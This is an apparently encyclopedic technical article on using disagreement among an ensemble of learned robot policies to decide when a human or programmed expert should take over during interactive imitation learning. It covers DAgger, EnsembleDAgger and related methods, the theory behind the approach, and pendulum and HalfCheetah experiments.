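# Ensemble disagreement as a trigger for expert takeover in imitation learning

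## What is a disagreement trigger?

A disagreement trigger is a rule for handing control of a robot from a learned controller to an expert. The robot runs several controllers for the same task at once and compares the actions they output. When the actions differ by more than a chosen amount, the expert takes over. The rule is used in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a robot learns a task by copying an expert. The expert is often a person with a joystick or steering wheel, and sometimes a conventional control program with better information than the robot will have.

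A learned controller, usually called a policy, maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. Several policies for the same task form an ensemble, and each policy is a member. The trigger is based on the idea that policies that learned from the same expert should agree in situations the expert demonstrated, but have no particular reason to agree elsewhere.

### Copying an expert, and how it goes wrong

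The simplest way to get a policy is behavior cloning. The expert performs the task several times, the system records each observation with the expert's action, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy to these pairs. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, training usually minimizes the average squared distance between the policy's actions and the expert's over the recorded pairs (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The policy takes no actions while the data is collected, so the data contains only states that the expert reached.

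When the policy drives the robot, a slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly different place, which changes its next observation. No fitted function is perfect, so the robot eventually reaches a state that no demonstration contains. The policy's action there is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the robot further from the demonstrated states. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot visits is called distribution shift (or covariate shift), and it still affects current systems. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a many-jointed robot hand controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Small errors in approach, finger contact or object position change what the robot observes next and lead it into states outside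 its training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how bad this can get. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, one would expect Tε of them. The actual bound is

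J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J is the total expected cost of a run, π is the learner, π\* is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square is there because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows: there are T chances to make one, and each can cost up to T steps of trouble. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, Tε is a single mistake, while T²ε is 100, a mistake at every step. That's a worst case, and many tasks are more forgiving, but problems do exist in which the cost grows this way.

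More demonstrations may not help. In one experiment, a simple controller learned to copy a human's steering in a kart racing game. Adding more laps of human driving did not improve it, because the laps were all alike and contained little about recovering from the controller's own mistakes. In a Super Mario game, a controller trained to copy an expert often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

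Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. It starts with a policy that copies the expert and lets that policy drive, while the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the policy reaches. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Optionally, the expert also takes control at random steps, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. On the kart track, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 data points, the policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

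DAgger's guarantee replaces the T² with uT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The mistakes people most want to prevent on a real machine are the ones the expert can't recover from, and for these u can be as large as T, which makes the guarantee no better than the one for behavior cloning.

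### Why a gate is wanted

DAgger requires a partly trained policy to control the system. A fall in a video game is harmless, but a mistake by a real car or a robot arm next to a person could injure someone. As Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) describe in *EnsembleDAgger*, letting the learner act takes the system to new states that are worth learning from, but some of those states may be failures.

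*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a further problem for the human, who needs to feel the machine respond in order to steer well. Someone who only labels actions while the policy drives gets no such feedback. If control switches at random between the human and the policy, the driver feels something like a lag in the steering and may overcorrect. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) makes the same criticism of constant switching.

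One way to avoid this problem is to never give the learner control during data collection. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes one such method, DART, which disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstrations so that the data includes recoveries. The paper's own method is meant to construct recovery examples from existing demonstrations alone. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate the learner's mistakes instead of observing them.

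The other way is to keep the learner in control and replace the coin toss with a better rule, called a gate, for choosing at each step whether the learner or the expert acts. A human can run the gate by watching the robot and stepping in whenever it seems about to fail, or the robot can run it by computing a warning signal and calling the human only when the signal is high.

Human-run gates are common today. *Learning to Fold* (2026), on a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, describes how its author took over by remote control as soon as the policy started to fail. This requires somebody to watch the robot all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that this is impractical when a few people look after many robots. A robot-run gate frees those people for other work, but its success depends on how good the warning signal is.

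### One time step with a ring and a peg

Hoque and colleagues tested their method on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it onto a fixed peg. A human gave 30 demonstrations, which yielded 2,687 state-action pairs. Five neural networks then learned from these pairs, each from its own bootstrap sample (a random draw with replacement that repeats some pairs and omits others).

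At each time step, all five networks receive the same input: the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation. Each returns five numbers. Two of them move the gripper horizontally, one moves it up or down, one rotates it, and one opens or closes it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gate's calculation. When the ring lies in a spot that many demonstrations covered, the five proposals for one horizontal movement are 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. Their mean is 0.11 and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.0002. When the ring has slipped and hangs at an odd angle, the proposals are 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2. Their mean is 0.12, so the average action alone would not reveal the problem, but their variance is about 0.12, nearly 600 times larger than before.

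The gate computes this variance for each of the five components, averages the results, and compares the average with a threshold. If the average is below the threshold, the robot carries out its own action and the next time step begins. If it is above, the human takes over at a keyboard, frees the ring, and gives control back once the problem is resolved. (The full method also has a second alarm, for risk, and its own rule for returning control.) The states and human actions from the takeover join the training data, and the five networks train again after the episode. If the ring later hangs at a similar angle, all five will have trained on relevant examples, so their proposals should be closer together.

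### A takeover protects the robot and teaches it

A takeover prevents harm and also supplies data. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses both effects in a car racing simulator. Because the expert takes the wheel before a crash, the run continues and yields examples from further down the road. The expert labels only the states in which the gate fired, so the new data concentrates on cases that are hard for the learner. *Learning to Fold* samples the human's corrections most heavily during training and reduces the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, since those actions led to the problem.

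The best time for an expert to take over can differ for safety and for teaching, though. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on a simulated drawer-opening task, in which the expert took over at one of six fixed time steps and contributed the same number of actions each time. After retraining, the policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. An expert who takes over immediately spends much of the effort on movements the robot may already manage. This is a single task and the best step will differ on others, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the most cautious gate also improves the policy most.

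### From disagreement to danger

The gate measures only how far apart the ensemble members' outputs are. Concluding from this that the expert should take over requires inferring that disagreement indicates unfamiliarity, that unfamiliarity indicates likely error, and that likely error indicates danger. Each inference can fail on its own. The gate also relies on these inferences when it doesn't trigger a takeover, because it then treats agreement as a sign of safety.

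Uncertainty about the right action has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more demonstrations would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty here means variation in the expert's own actions, which remains however much data one collects. A disagreement trigger is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty. If an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, members of an ensemble may disagree in a familiar state and cause a false alarm. Menda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert mostly has one way of doing things. The trigger can also miss a new state, because similar networks trained on overlapping data can all make the same wrong guess.

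**Unfamiliarity and error.** A policy may cope well with a new state. For example, a ring two centimeters outside the demonstrated area probably needs much the same movement as one just inside it. The policy can also fail in familiar states, for instance when the network is too small to reproduce the expert's actions or when the camera doesn't show what the expert can see.

How much an error matters depends on where it happens. Hoque and colleagues note that a gripper can stray from the expert's path in free space without harm, while the same deviation ruins a grasp. Their more worrying examples are bottleneck states, which the task must pass through and where small errors cause failure, such as when a robot brings a fork close to a person's mouth. Such a state is familiar from every demonstration, so the ensemble members may well agree there even though there is little room for error.

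Menda and colleagues give a reason to expect the whole chain to hold in many tasks. Experts tend to keep their distance from walls, edges and other cars, so a state that looks unlike anything in the demonstrations is more likely to be close to a failure. This is plausible for a careful driver, but it fails in tasks that force the expert to work close to danger. Menda and colleagues name bottlenecks as the case their assumption doesn't cover.

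Kelly and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement predicts danger in simulated driving between stationary cars. They set a disagreement threshold using the moments when a human driver had chosen to step in. Then they started the trained policy in states on either side of that threshold, all with a stationary car less than 8 meters ahead in both lanes. The policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometer when it started in low-disagreement states and about 7.5 when it started in high-disagreement states. It also left the road 20 times as often from the high-disagreement states. Disagreement therefore helps predict danger, at least on a road where the expert keeps a margin. Low disagreement is far from a guarantee of safety, though, because the policy still had some collisions after starting in those states.

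### Where the idea came from

The use of disagreement to decide when to consult a teacher predates its use in robotics. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several learners on the same examples and asking the teacher about an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. In one of its two toy problems, the learners must find a number between 0 and 1, and the teacher answers each guess only with "higher" or "lower". Most random guesses soon become useless because they fall outside the range still in question. A guess that splits a large committee evenly cuts that range roughly in half, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The implementation draws random inputs until one causes disagreement, which is close to what a gate does with the states a robot passes through. But the method was designed to reduce the number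 of questions, in a setting where the teacher never errs, the learners can match it perfectly, and a wrong answer hurts nobody.

SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016) trains a second network to predict, without asking the expert, whether the learner's action will be too far from the expert's. DropoutDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) instead uses the spread of the learner's own proposed actions, which it gets by running one network many times with random parts switched off. EnsembleDAgger, published by the same three researchers in 2018, replaces that single network with an ensemble and lets the learner act only where the variance among the members' actions is low and their average action is close to the expert's.

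## Why do the policies disagree in unfamiliar states?

Training compares a policy's actions with the expert's only in the recorded states. If the network is large enough and trains for long enough, every member of the ensemble ends up close to the expert's action in those states, and therefore close to every other member. In other states, a member's output depends on how its network happens to generalize and on any assumptions built into it beforehand, as *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) explains. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for improving cloned robot policies, calls an ordinary network's behavior outside the demonstrations undefined.

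The ensemble's policies start out different because they have different random weights, different samples of the data, or both. Training removes these differences in states the demonstrations cover but leaves many of them elsewhere.

### Fitting a line to 21 states

The effect is easiest to calculate when each policy is a straight line. Let the state s and the action each be a single number. The expert demonstrates in 21 evenly spaced states from −1 to 1, and the expert's actions scatter around a true line with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each member receives its own 21 demonstrations in these states, with fresh scatter, and fits a line by least squares. The variance of the members' actions in state s is then

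0.01 × (1/21 + s²/7.7).

The factor 0.01 is the variance of the expert's scatter. The term 1/21 reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, which averaging over 21 actions reduces. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope. In that term, 7.7 is the sum of the squared states, and s² appears because an error in slope moves the line more at states farther from the center.

The variance is about 0.0005 at s = 0, 0.0018 at the edge of the data, and about 0.012 at s = 3, which is about 25 times the value at the center. The fitted lines are close together near the center and spread apart farther out.

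The variance among the lines is epistemic: four times as many demonstrations in each state would cut it to a quarter everywhere.

### When the expert's actions contain no noise

Many experts in this field are control programs that always output the same action in the same state. For such an expert, the 0.01 in the formula becomes zero, and the disagreement disappears everywhere. Any two noise-free points determine a line, so all members recover the same one and agree equally well at s = 3 and s = 0. Their shared prediction is correct if the expert's rule is linear. But if the expert's action stops growing at some limit, as the motor torque does in the pendulum task of Menda and colleagues, lines fitted below the limit would agree perfectly on a wrong action above it.

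Bootstrap samples do not help here, because every sample of noise-free points lies on the same line. Osband and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning. If every reward an agent has received is zero, an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples may learn to predict zero in every state, including those the agent has never visited.

With a deterministic expert, then, disagreement requires policies flexible enough that many different functions fit the demonstrations, and random starting weights that lead the members to different ones. A single unit of a neural network shows how this works. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Suppose each member contains the unit c × max(0, s − 1). In all 21 demonstrated states it outputs zero, so it has no effect on the training error, and training never changes c. At s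 = 3 the unit adds 2c to the action. If the starting values of c have a standard deviation of 0.1, this unit alone gives the members' actions a standard deviation of 0.2 there, although they agree perfectly on every demonstration. (A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink c. Menda and colleagues used a very small one for the pendulum.)

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the corresponding formula for a whole network. It holds in the limit of infinitely wide layers, when training on squared error continues until the network fits the data exactly:

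f(s) = μ(s) + f₀(s) − w(s) · f₀(S).

Here f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, and f₀(S) lists its values in the demonstrated states S. The weights w(s) depend on the network's design and on where the states lie. The term μ(s) is the same for every member. In a demonstrated state, w(s) selects f₀(s) from f₀(S), so the last two terms cancel and all members output μ(s). In other states, they cancel only to the extent that f₀(S) predicts f₀(s). The remainder accounts for all of the members' disagreement, which can therefore occur even when the data contain no noise.

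There is some evidence that this source matters more than the data sample in practice. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the uncertainty of neural network classifiers into a part due to resampling the training data and a part due to random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The seeds accounted for most of the uncertainty. The pendulum experiment suggests the same for control. Menda and colleagues trained ten networks on a deterministic expert's actions and found that the states with low variance were near the demonstrated ones.

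### The comparison with a Gaussian process

EnsembleDAgger's authors present their ensemble as an approximation to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that computes its own uncertainty exactly. A Gaussian process assumes that the unknown function's values in any set of states follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel, k(s, s′), sets how strongly the values in two states vary together. With the widely used squared-exponential kernel, neighboring states have nearly the same value and distant states are nearly independent. After noise-free observations in the states S, the variance of the prediction in a state s is

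k(s, s) − k(s, S) K⁻¹ k(S, s),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the observed states. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the reduction that the data provides.

With one demonstration, and a kernel whose variance and length scale are both 1, the formula gives a variance of 1 − exp(−d²) at distance d from the demonstration. That is 0 at the demonstration, 0.22 half a unit away, 0.63 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. So the variance grows with distance but levels off at 1, its value before any data, whereas in the line example it grows without limit. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the demonstrations are, not on the expert's actions, so it is a natural measure of novelty.

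The exact calculation becomes too slow on large datasets because it inverts a matrix with one row per training pair, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pairs. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, put the practical limit at around 10,000 pairs. Menda and colleagues use an ensemble for this reason, and also because neural networks cope better with inputs that have many dimensions.

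### Members as samples from a posterior

Bayesian statistics offers a way to interpret the disagreement. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions the expert might be following. The demonstrations update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to functions that fit them. If each ensemble member were an independent random draw from the posterior, the variance among members would estimate the posterior variance, and adding members would improve the estimate. Disagreement would then measure how uncertain the right action remains after the demonstrations, given the prior.

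For linear policies with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the following procedure produces such draws. It adds fresh noise to every recorded action, draws random weights from the prior, and fits the noisy actions while penalizing the squared distance from those weights. If the prior is very broad, the penalty vanishes and the procedure reduces to the line fitting above, so the variance calculated there is also a posterior variance. Bootstrap samples can replace the added noise. Jain and Bates fitted a two-parameter logistic curve to each of 100 bootstrap samples, and the resulting curves closely resembled 100 draws from the true posterior.

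For neural networks, the posterior reading is only an approximation, and He and colleagues explain why it fails even at infinite width. One kernel describes how the random starting function varies from state to state, and a second describes how a training step on one state changes the output in another. The formula for the leftover starting function yields posterior draws only if the two kernels are proportional, and in ordinary training they are not. They do match if training adjusts only the network's last layer, an equivalence that *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) also reviews for noisy data. But then the earlier layers stay random instead of adapting to the task.

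In the same infinite-width setting, an ordinary ensemble's variance is never larger than that of the Gaussian process posterior with the same average prediction. He and colleagues illustrate this with 20 noisy samples of x sin(x) in two clusters, where an ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the clusters. Underestimating uncertainty is dangerous for a gate because it leads to fewer expert takeovers. A lower threshold can compensate if the shortfall in variance is about the same in all states, but that isn't guaranteed.

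*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) raises the more basic objection that disagreement among members need not measure how much data is missing. The paper studies models with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer that starts at zero, with more random features than training pairs. In these models, the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger.

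If the features follow a normal distribution, the ensemble's variance matches the Gaussian process's up to a constant factor, which is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1) for D features and N training pairs. The size of the disagreement therefore still depends on the network. With 6 training pairs, going from 200 features to 400 roughly halves the variance everywhere, with no new demonstrations. With the threshold-type units that real networks use, the shape of the variance can also differ. In an example with 6 points and 200 features, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's across the input range.

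This is consistent with the infinite-width result of He and colleagues, because the two kinds of ensemble differ in their source of randomness. He and colleagues' networks start from a random function that persists however wide the layers are, while the models of Dern and colleagues start from zero and differ only in their features. Real ensembles usually contain both kinds of randomness, so a threshold that works for one network design may not work for another.

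Ensembles do well in benchmarks despite the weak theory behind them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude from the literature that ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods, though the lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting weights settle on substantially different solutions, while approximations that need less compute explore small variations of one. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, attribute the disagreement to unmanageable randomness that may easily collapse, so they add a training objective that pushes the ensemble toward a Gaussian process posterior.

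### Testing the resemblance

Menda and colleagues checked the resemblance directly before choosing their method. They took eight noise-free samples of the function sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx) and fitted four models to them:

- a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, as the reference;
- an ensemble of ten networks trained on squared error for 300 passes through the data;
- an ensemble of ten networks that each predict a mean and a variance, trained on likelihood for 2,400 passes;
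- a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off a quarter of its units at each query, also trained for 2,400 passes.

They then compared the means and standard deviations for x between −1.5 and 1.5. Both ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process. The squared-error ensemble needed an eighth of the training passes, so EnsembleDAgger uses it.

The test is weak support for the general claim. The researchers compared the results by eye, on one function of one variable. Before plotting, they also rescaled each model's standard deviations so that their sum matched the Gaussian process's, which hides any overall over- or underconfidence. This is less of a problem for a gate, because whoever sets the threshold can adjust for a constant factor. The shape of the curve matters more, and eight points on one curve are little evidence of its shape in a robot's state space. The data also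 had no noise, so the test could not show the likelihood-trained ensemble's main advantage, which is estimating noise.

Dropout's poor showing may come from how it handles repeated data. Osband and colleagues prove that repeating every data point any number of times leaves the optimal dropout distribution unchanged, whereas a posterior that treats the copies as separate observations would narrow. In the line example, four times as many demonstrations cut the variance to a quarter, but copies of the same demonstrations would not justify that much extra confidence.

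Grogan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in fluid dynamics, using a known formula with two inputs and three outputs, so their data was noise-free too. They trained a Gaussian process, a dropout network and an ensemble of 40 squared-error networks on one part of the input space and tested them on all of it, then repeated this with a different part left out. Both times the Gaussian process made smaller errors, but the ensemble had a better log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the true value a higher probability. Dropout scored far worse than either.

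In the second case, the ensemble's uncertainty followed the actual errors better than the Gaussian process's, which simply grew with distance from the training data. The largest errors did not occur at the furthest points. But the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data. A robot drifting out of familiar states crosses that border first, so an ensemble with this fault would trigger the takeover late.

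Disagreement can also be misleadingly low very far from the training data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), on models of the forces between atoms, discusses ensembles that underestimate their uncertainty in extreme extrapolation. One explanation it offers is that the members' outputs become nearly identical there. The same could happen with robot policies that squash their actions into a fixed range, because members whose actions all approach the same limit will agree however unfamiliar the state is.

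The policies can also agree in an unfamiliar state, because calculating their disagreement doesn't involve explicitly comparing the state with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about ensembles of networks that replace engineering simulations. Palenicek and colleagues instead build such a comparison into a single policy network. Its last layer uses features whose similarity depends on the distance between two inputs, so the policy returns to a broad spread of actions far from the demonstrations, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior.

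## How does EnsembleDAgger decide who acts?

EnsembleDAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of driving, labeling and retraining, but no longer chooses at random who acts. Instead, at every time step it compares the ensemble members' actions with one another and their average action with the expert's.

### The algorithm

The full procedure of Menda and colleagues is:

1. The expert performs the task alone. The recorded observations and actions form the first dataset, and every member trains on it.
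2. A new run begins. At each time step, every member proposes an action for the current observation, and so does the expert. The gate computes the mean of the members' actions, ā, and their variance, σ².
3. If ‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ, where a\* is the expert's action, the robot carries out ā. Otherwise it carries out a\*.
4. The system stores the observation together with a\*, whoever acted.
5. After the run, every member trains again on all the data collected so far, and the procedure returns to step 2.

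The first condition in step 3 is the discrepancy rule and the second is the doubt rule. The user picks the thresholds τ (tau) and χ (chi).

For example, a motor might accept torques between −1 and 1, with τ = 0.05 and χ = 0.001. If the members propose 0.40 on average with a variance of 0.0004, and the expert proposes 0.30, the squared difference is 0.01. Both conditions hold, so the learner acts. If the expert proposes 0.70 instead, the squared difference is 0.09 and the expert acts, even though the members agree. The expert also acts if the members' average matches its torque exactly but their variance is 0.02, because the match might be luck.

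The gate repeats this test at every time step without using the previous result, so control can switch back and forth quickly. This causes no trouble when the expert is a control program, as in all of the paper's experiments, but a human expert would face the switching problem that Kelly and colleagues describe.

At extreme thresholds, EnsembleDAgger reduces to simpler methods. As τ → ∞, only the doubt rule can block the learner. As χ → ∞, only the discrepancy rule remains. SafeDAgger approximates this discrepancy rule with a trained classifier, while EnsembleDAgger uses the expert's actual action. With both thresholds infinite, the learner always acts. If either threshold is close to zero, the expert acts almost all the time and the method becomes behavior cloning with extra demonstrations.

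### Calling an expert who is not there

The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at the current step, so a human expert must already be watching and steering before the gate can apply it. Only the doubt rule can call an expert who is busy elsewhere, because it needs only the members' proposed actions.

The full method needs the expert at every step. When the doubt rule is satisfied, the discrepancy rule compares the expert's action with the novice's, and when it is not satisfied, the expert has to act. Menda and colleagues remark that their method saves queries because the expert's action matters only once the doubt rule is satisfied, but it saves them only if one drops the discrepancy rule by setting τ = ∞. Step 4 must then change as well, because the system can store an expert action only for the steps at which an expert was present. Saving queries was not their aim, and their experts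 were programs that were easy to query.

Another option is to predict the discrepancy, as SafeDAgger's classifier does. Zhang and Cho, who introduced the threshold τ, expected this to be easier than learning to drive, since it might only require telling a crowded road from an empty one. But a classifier trained on familiar states can also be wrong in unfamiliar ones, so the system still needs a way to recognize them.

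*BAgger*, by Cronrath, Jorge and colleagues, deals with this by predicting both the size of the discrepancy and the uncertainty of that prediction. The learner acts only if the predicted discrepancy plus two standard deviations is at most τ. A state can fail this test because the learner is probably wrong there or because the prediction is too uncertain. Over 100 episodes on a simulated two-joint arm, BAgger used 1,872 expert actions on average, compared with 1,656 for SafeDAgger and 5,000 for DAgger. Its total reward was about −800, compared with −46,700 for SafeDAgger and −14,800 for DAgger (closer to zero is better). On a simulated hopping robot, BAgger needed the fewest queries, but its advantage in reward was much smaller. Cronrath and colleagues explain that hopping repeatedly returns to similar states, which leaves less novelty to detect.

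Later systems also use the two rules at different moments. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) separates the decision to call the expert from the decision to end the takeover. The gate has to call the expert without knowing the expert's action. Once the expert is acting, the gate can compare the expert's action with the learner's and return control when they are close enough. The paper's method replaces the variance with a trained estimate of whether a human would step in, but keeps the action difference for ending the takeover.

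### The assumptions behind the rules

Menda and colleagues describe an ideal gate as one that lets the learner act whenever the chance of reaching an unsafe state is low enough. They treat the learner's action as a disturbed version of the expert's. A robot tolerates less disturbance next to a wall than in open space, so the permitted discrepancy between the two actions should be smaller near danger. A single threshold τ is too strict in open space or too lax near the wall, and often both.

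The robot has no record of which states are dangerous, so EnsembleDAgger uses doubt as a proxy for closeness to failure. This assumes that experts stay away from dangerous states, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be close to failure. Menda and colleagues also assume that limiting the difference between the robot's action and the expert's limits the probability of failure. The allowed difference should be smaller near failure states, so it should also be smaller where doubt is high.

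The permitted discrepancy should therefore fall smoothly as doubt rises. Menda and colleagues experimented with making it proportional to the inverse of doubt, but any such formula has parameters that need tuning. They settled on two thresholds because these are easy to interpret. The thresholds crudely approximate the smooth curve by allowing the learner a discrepancy of up to τ when its doubt is below χ, and none when its doubt is above χ.

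The argument depends most on the assumption that experts avoid danger, which concerns the expert and the task, not the learning algorithm. Demonstrations that keep a wide margin from danger contain no information about what lies beyond that margin. A state just outside the demonstrations may be open floor or the top of a staircase, and doubt can be equally high in both cases. On open floor, high doubt gives the expert some unnecessary work.

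Menda and colleagues also expected the exact value of τ to matter less than that of χ. Doubt is low mainly in familiar states, where the learner should copy the expert well, so the discrepancy rule would seldom block an action that the doubt rule had allowed.

### Mapping the two rules on a pendulum

The first test system is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to bring to rest at angle zero. Its state consists of only an angle and an angular velocity, so the researchers could plot every state in two dimensions and mark where each rule lets the learner act. The expert is a formula that converts the state into a torque between −1 and 1. This torque is too weak for even the expert to recover from every state, and a run fails if it reaches a state from which the expert can't recover.

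The learner consisted of ten networks with four hidden layers each. In every round it collected one run of at most 100 time steps from a random starting state, and the sequence of starting states was the same for both rules.

To compare the rules fairly, Menda and colleagues let the learner act on the same share of the map under each rule, and they increased that share steadily from round to round. Before each run, they searched for the χ or τ that produced a permitted region of that size. The doubt rule's region surrounded the states in the training data, while much of the discrepancy rule's region was scattered across the map, often in dangerous places.

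The scatter arises because, far from the data, the learner's torque is wrong in most states, too high in some and too low in others. Between those areas there must be states where it happens to equal the expert's torque, and the difference is small in a band around them. The discrepancy rule lets the learner act throughout this band.

When the learner matches the expert by luck, it does no harm at that step, because the robot does what the expert would have done. But the rule also lets the learner act when its action is only close to the expert's. With τ = 0.05, the learner's torque may differ from the expert's by as much as 0.22, about a ninth of the full range. An error of that size may be too large near the edge of the region from which the expert can recover.

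The rules also produced different training data. Under the doubt rule, the learner moved to the edge of the familiar region before the expert took over, so each run added expert actions in states slightly beyond the old data. The discrepancy rule rarely let the learner leave the expert's usual path, so the new data was little more useful than data from additional behavior cloning. After training under the doubt rule, the learner could stabilize the pendulum alone from a much larger set of states. The published maps cover the first three rounds of one experiment, so they are better evidence of where each rule gives the learner control than of how often it fails.

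A second pendulum experiment measured failures. Nobody can search for thresholds this way on a complicated robot, so the researchers fixed them in advance, with χ = 0.001 for the doubt rule and τ = 0.1 or 0.05 for the discrepancy rule. They trained for six rounds and repeated the experiment 30 times. The doubt rule had no failures and produced the best learner. Both versions of the discrepancy rule had some failures. The stricter version had fewer, but its learner improved more slowly.

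With zero failures in 30 repetitions, the true failure rate in any one round could still be nearly 10% by the usual 95% standard, although six rounds in a row without a failure make a rate that high unlikely. The larger problem is that the discrepancy rule was set less strictly than the doubt rule. Its permitted regions were many times larger, so some of the difference in failures may reflect how much freedom the learner had. Strictness can't explain the difference in learning, though, because the doubt rule led to better training data even though it gave the learner control in fewer states. This fits what the maps showed.

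### A running robot with more dimensions

The second test system, HalfCheetah, is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The learner receives 18 numbers and outputs six, and the score depends on how far the robot runs. Another learning algorithm trained the expert policy on this score. The expert's actions are partly random, but each ensemble member predicts a single action because networks that do this are easier to train.

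Menda and colleagues reduced the ensemble to five small networks to save computing time. Training lasted seven rounds, each adding one run of at most 100 time steps. They tested five settings of each rule:

| Gate | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Doubt rule alone | χ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Discrepancy rule alone | τ = 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 |
| Both rules | the same values in pairs, from τ = 0.2 with χ = 0.02 up to τ = 5 with χ = 0.5 |

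In each pair, τ is ten times χ. At this ratio, the two rules blocked the learner from acting about equally often in the first round. Each setting was run 100 times.

For each setting, the researchers recorded two scores, both summed over the seven rounds. The first is the score of the learner running alone, which is high if the learner improves quickly. The second is the score of the learner and expert together under the gate. A looser threshold usually raises the first score and lowers the second, so the rules have to be compared across their whole ranges of settings. For the same drop in the second score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule did.

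HalfCheetah has no direct measure of safety, so Menda and colleagues use the combined score as a stand-in. They reason that a robot that keeps scoring well has probably avoided states one might call failures. This is reasonable for a runner that stumbles, but the same score could result from many small slowdowns or from one fall that would have broken a real machine.

The case for using both rules together is weaker than the case for the doubt rule alone. The combined gate always raised the joint score, as expected, because the expert acts whenever either rule requires it. But Menda and colleagues report that the learner itself did only slightly better than with the doubt rule alone, at τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05. They tried only pairs of τ and χ with one fixed ratio, so better combinations may exist.

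The discrepancy rule can add protection against confident mistakes. The doubt rule does not limit how far the learner's action may be from the expert's in a familiar state, so if the ensemble members agree on a bad action, only the discrepancy rule can stop it. A robot that works alone and uses only the doubt rule to decide when to call its expert lacks this protection.

These results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from two small simulated systems with programs as experts. EnsembleDAgger's advantage over SafeDAgger has varied since. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) gave several methods 20 extra demonstrations in ten simulated settings. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger finished within about five percentage points of each other in nine settings, and EnsembleDAgger was 15 points ahead in the tenth.

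### Choosing the thresholds

Menda and colleagues provide no method for choosing χ and τ, which they name as a limitation. A good value of χ depends on how strongly the members disagree, which nobody knows before training them. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, used the doubt rule alone in a simulated task with narrow openings. When they varied χ between 0.0001 and 0.001, higher success during training came with lower success for the final policy.

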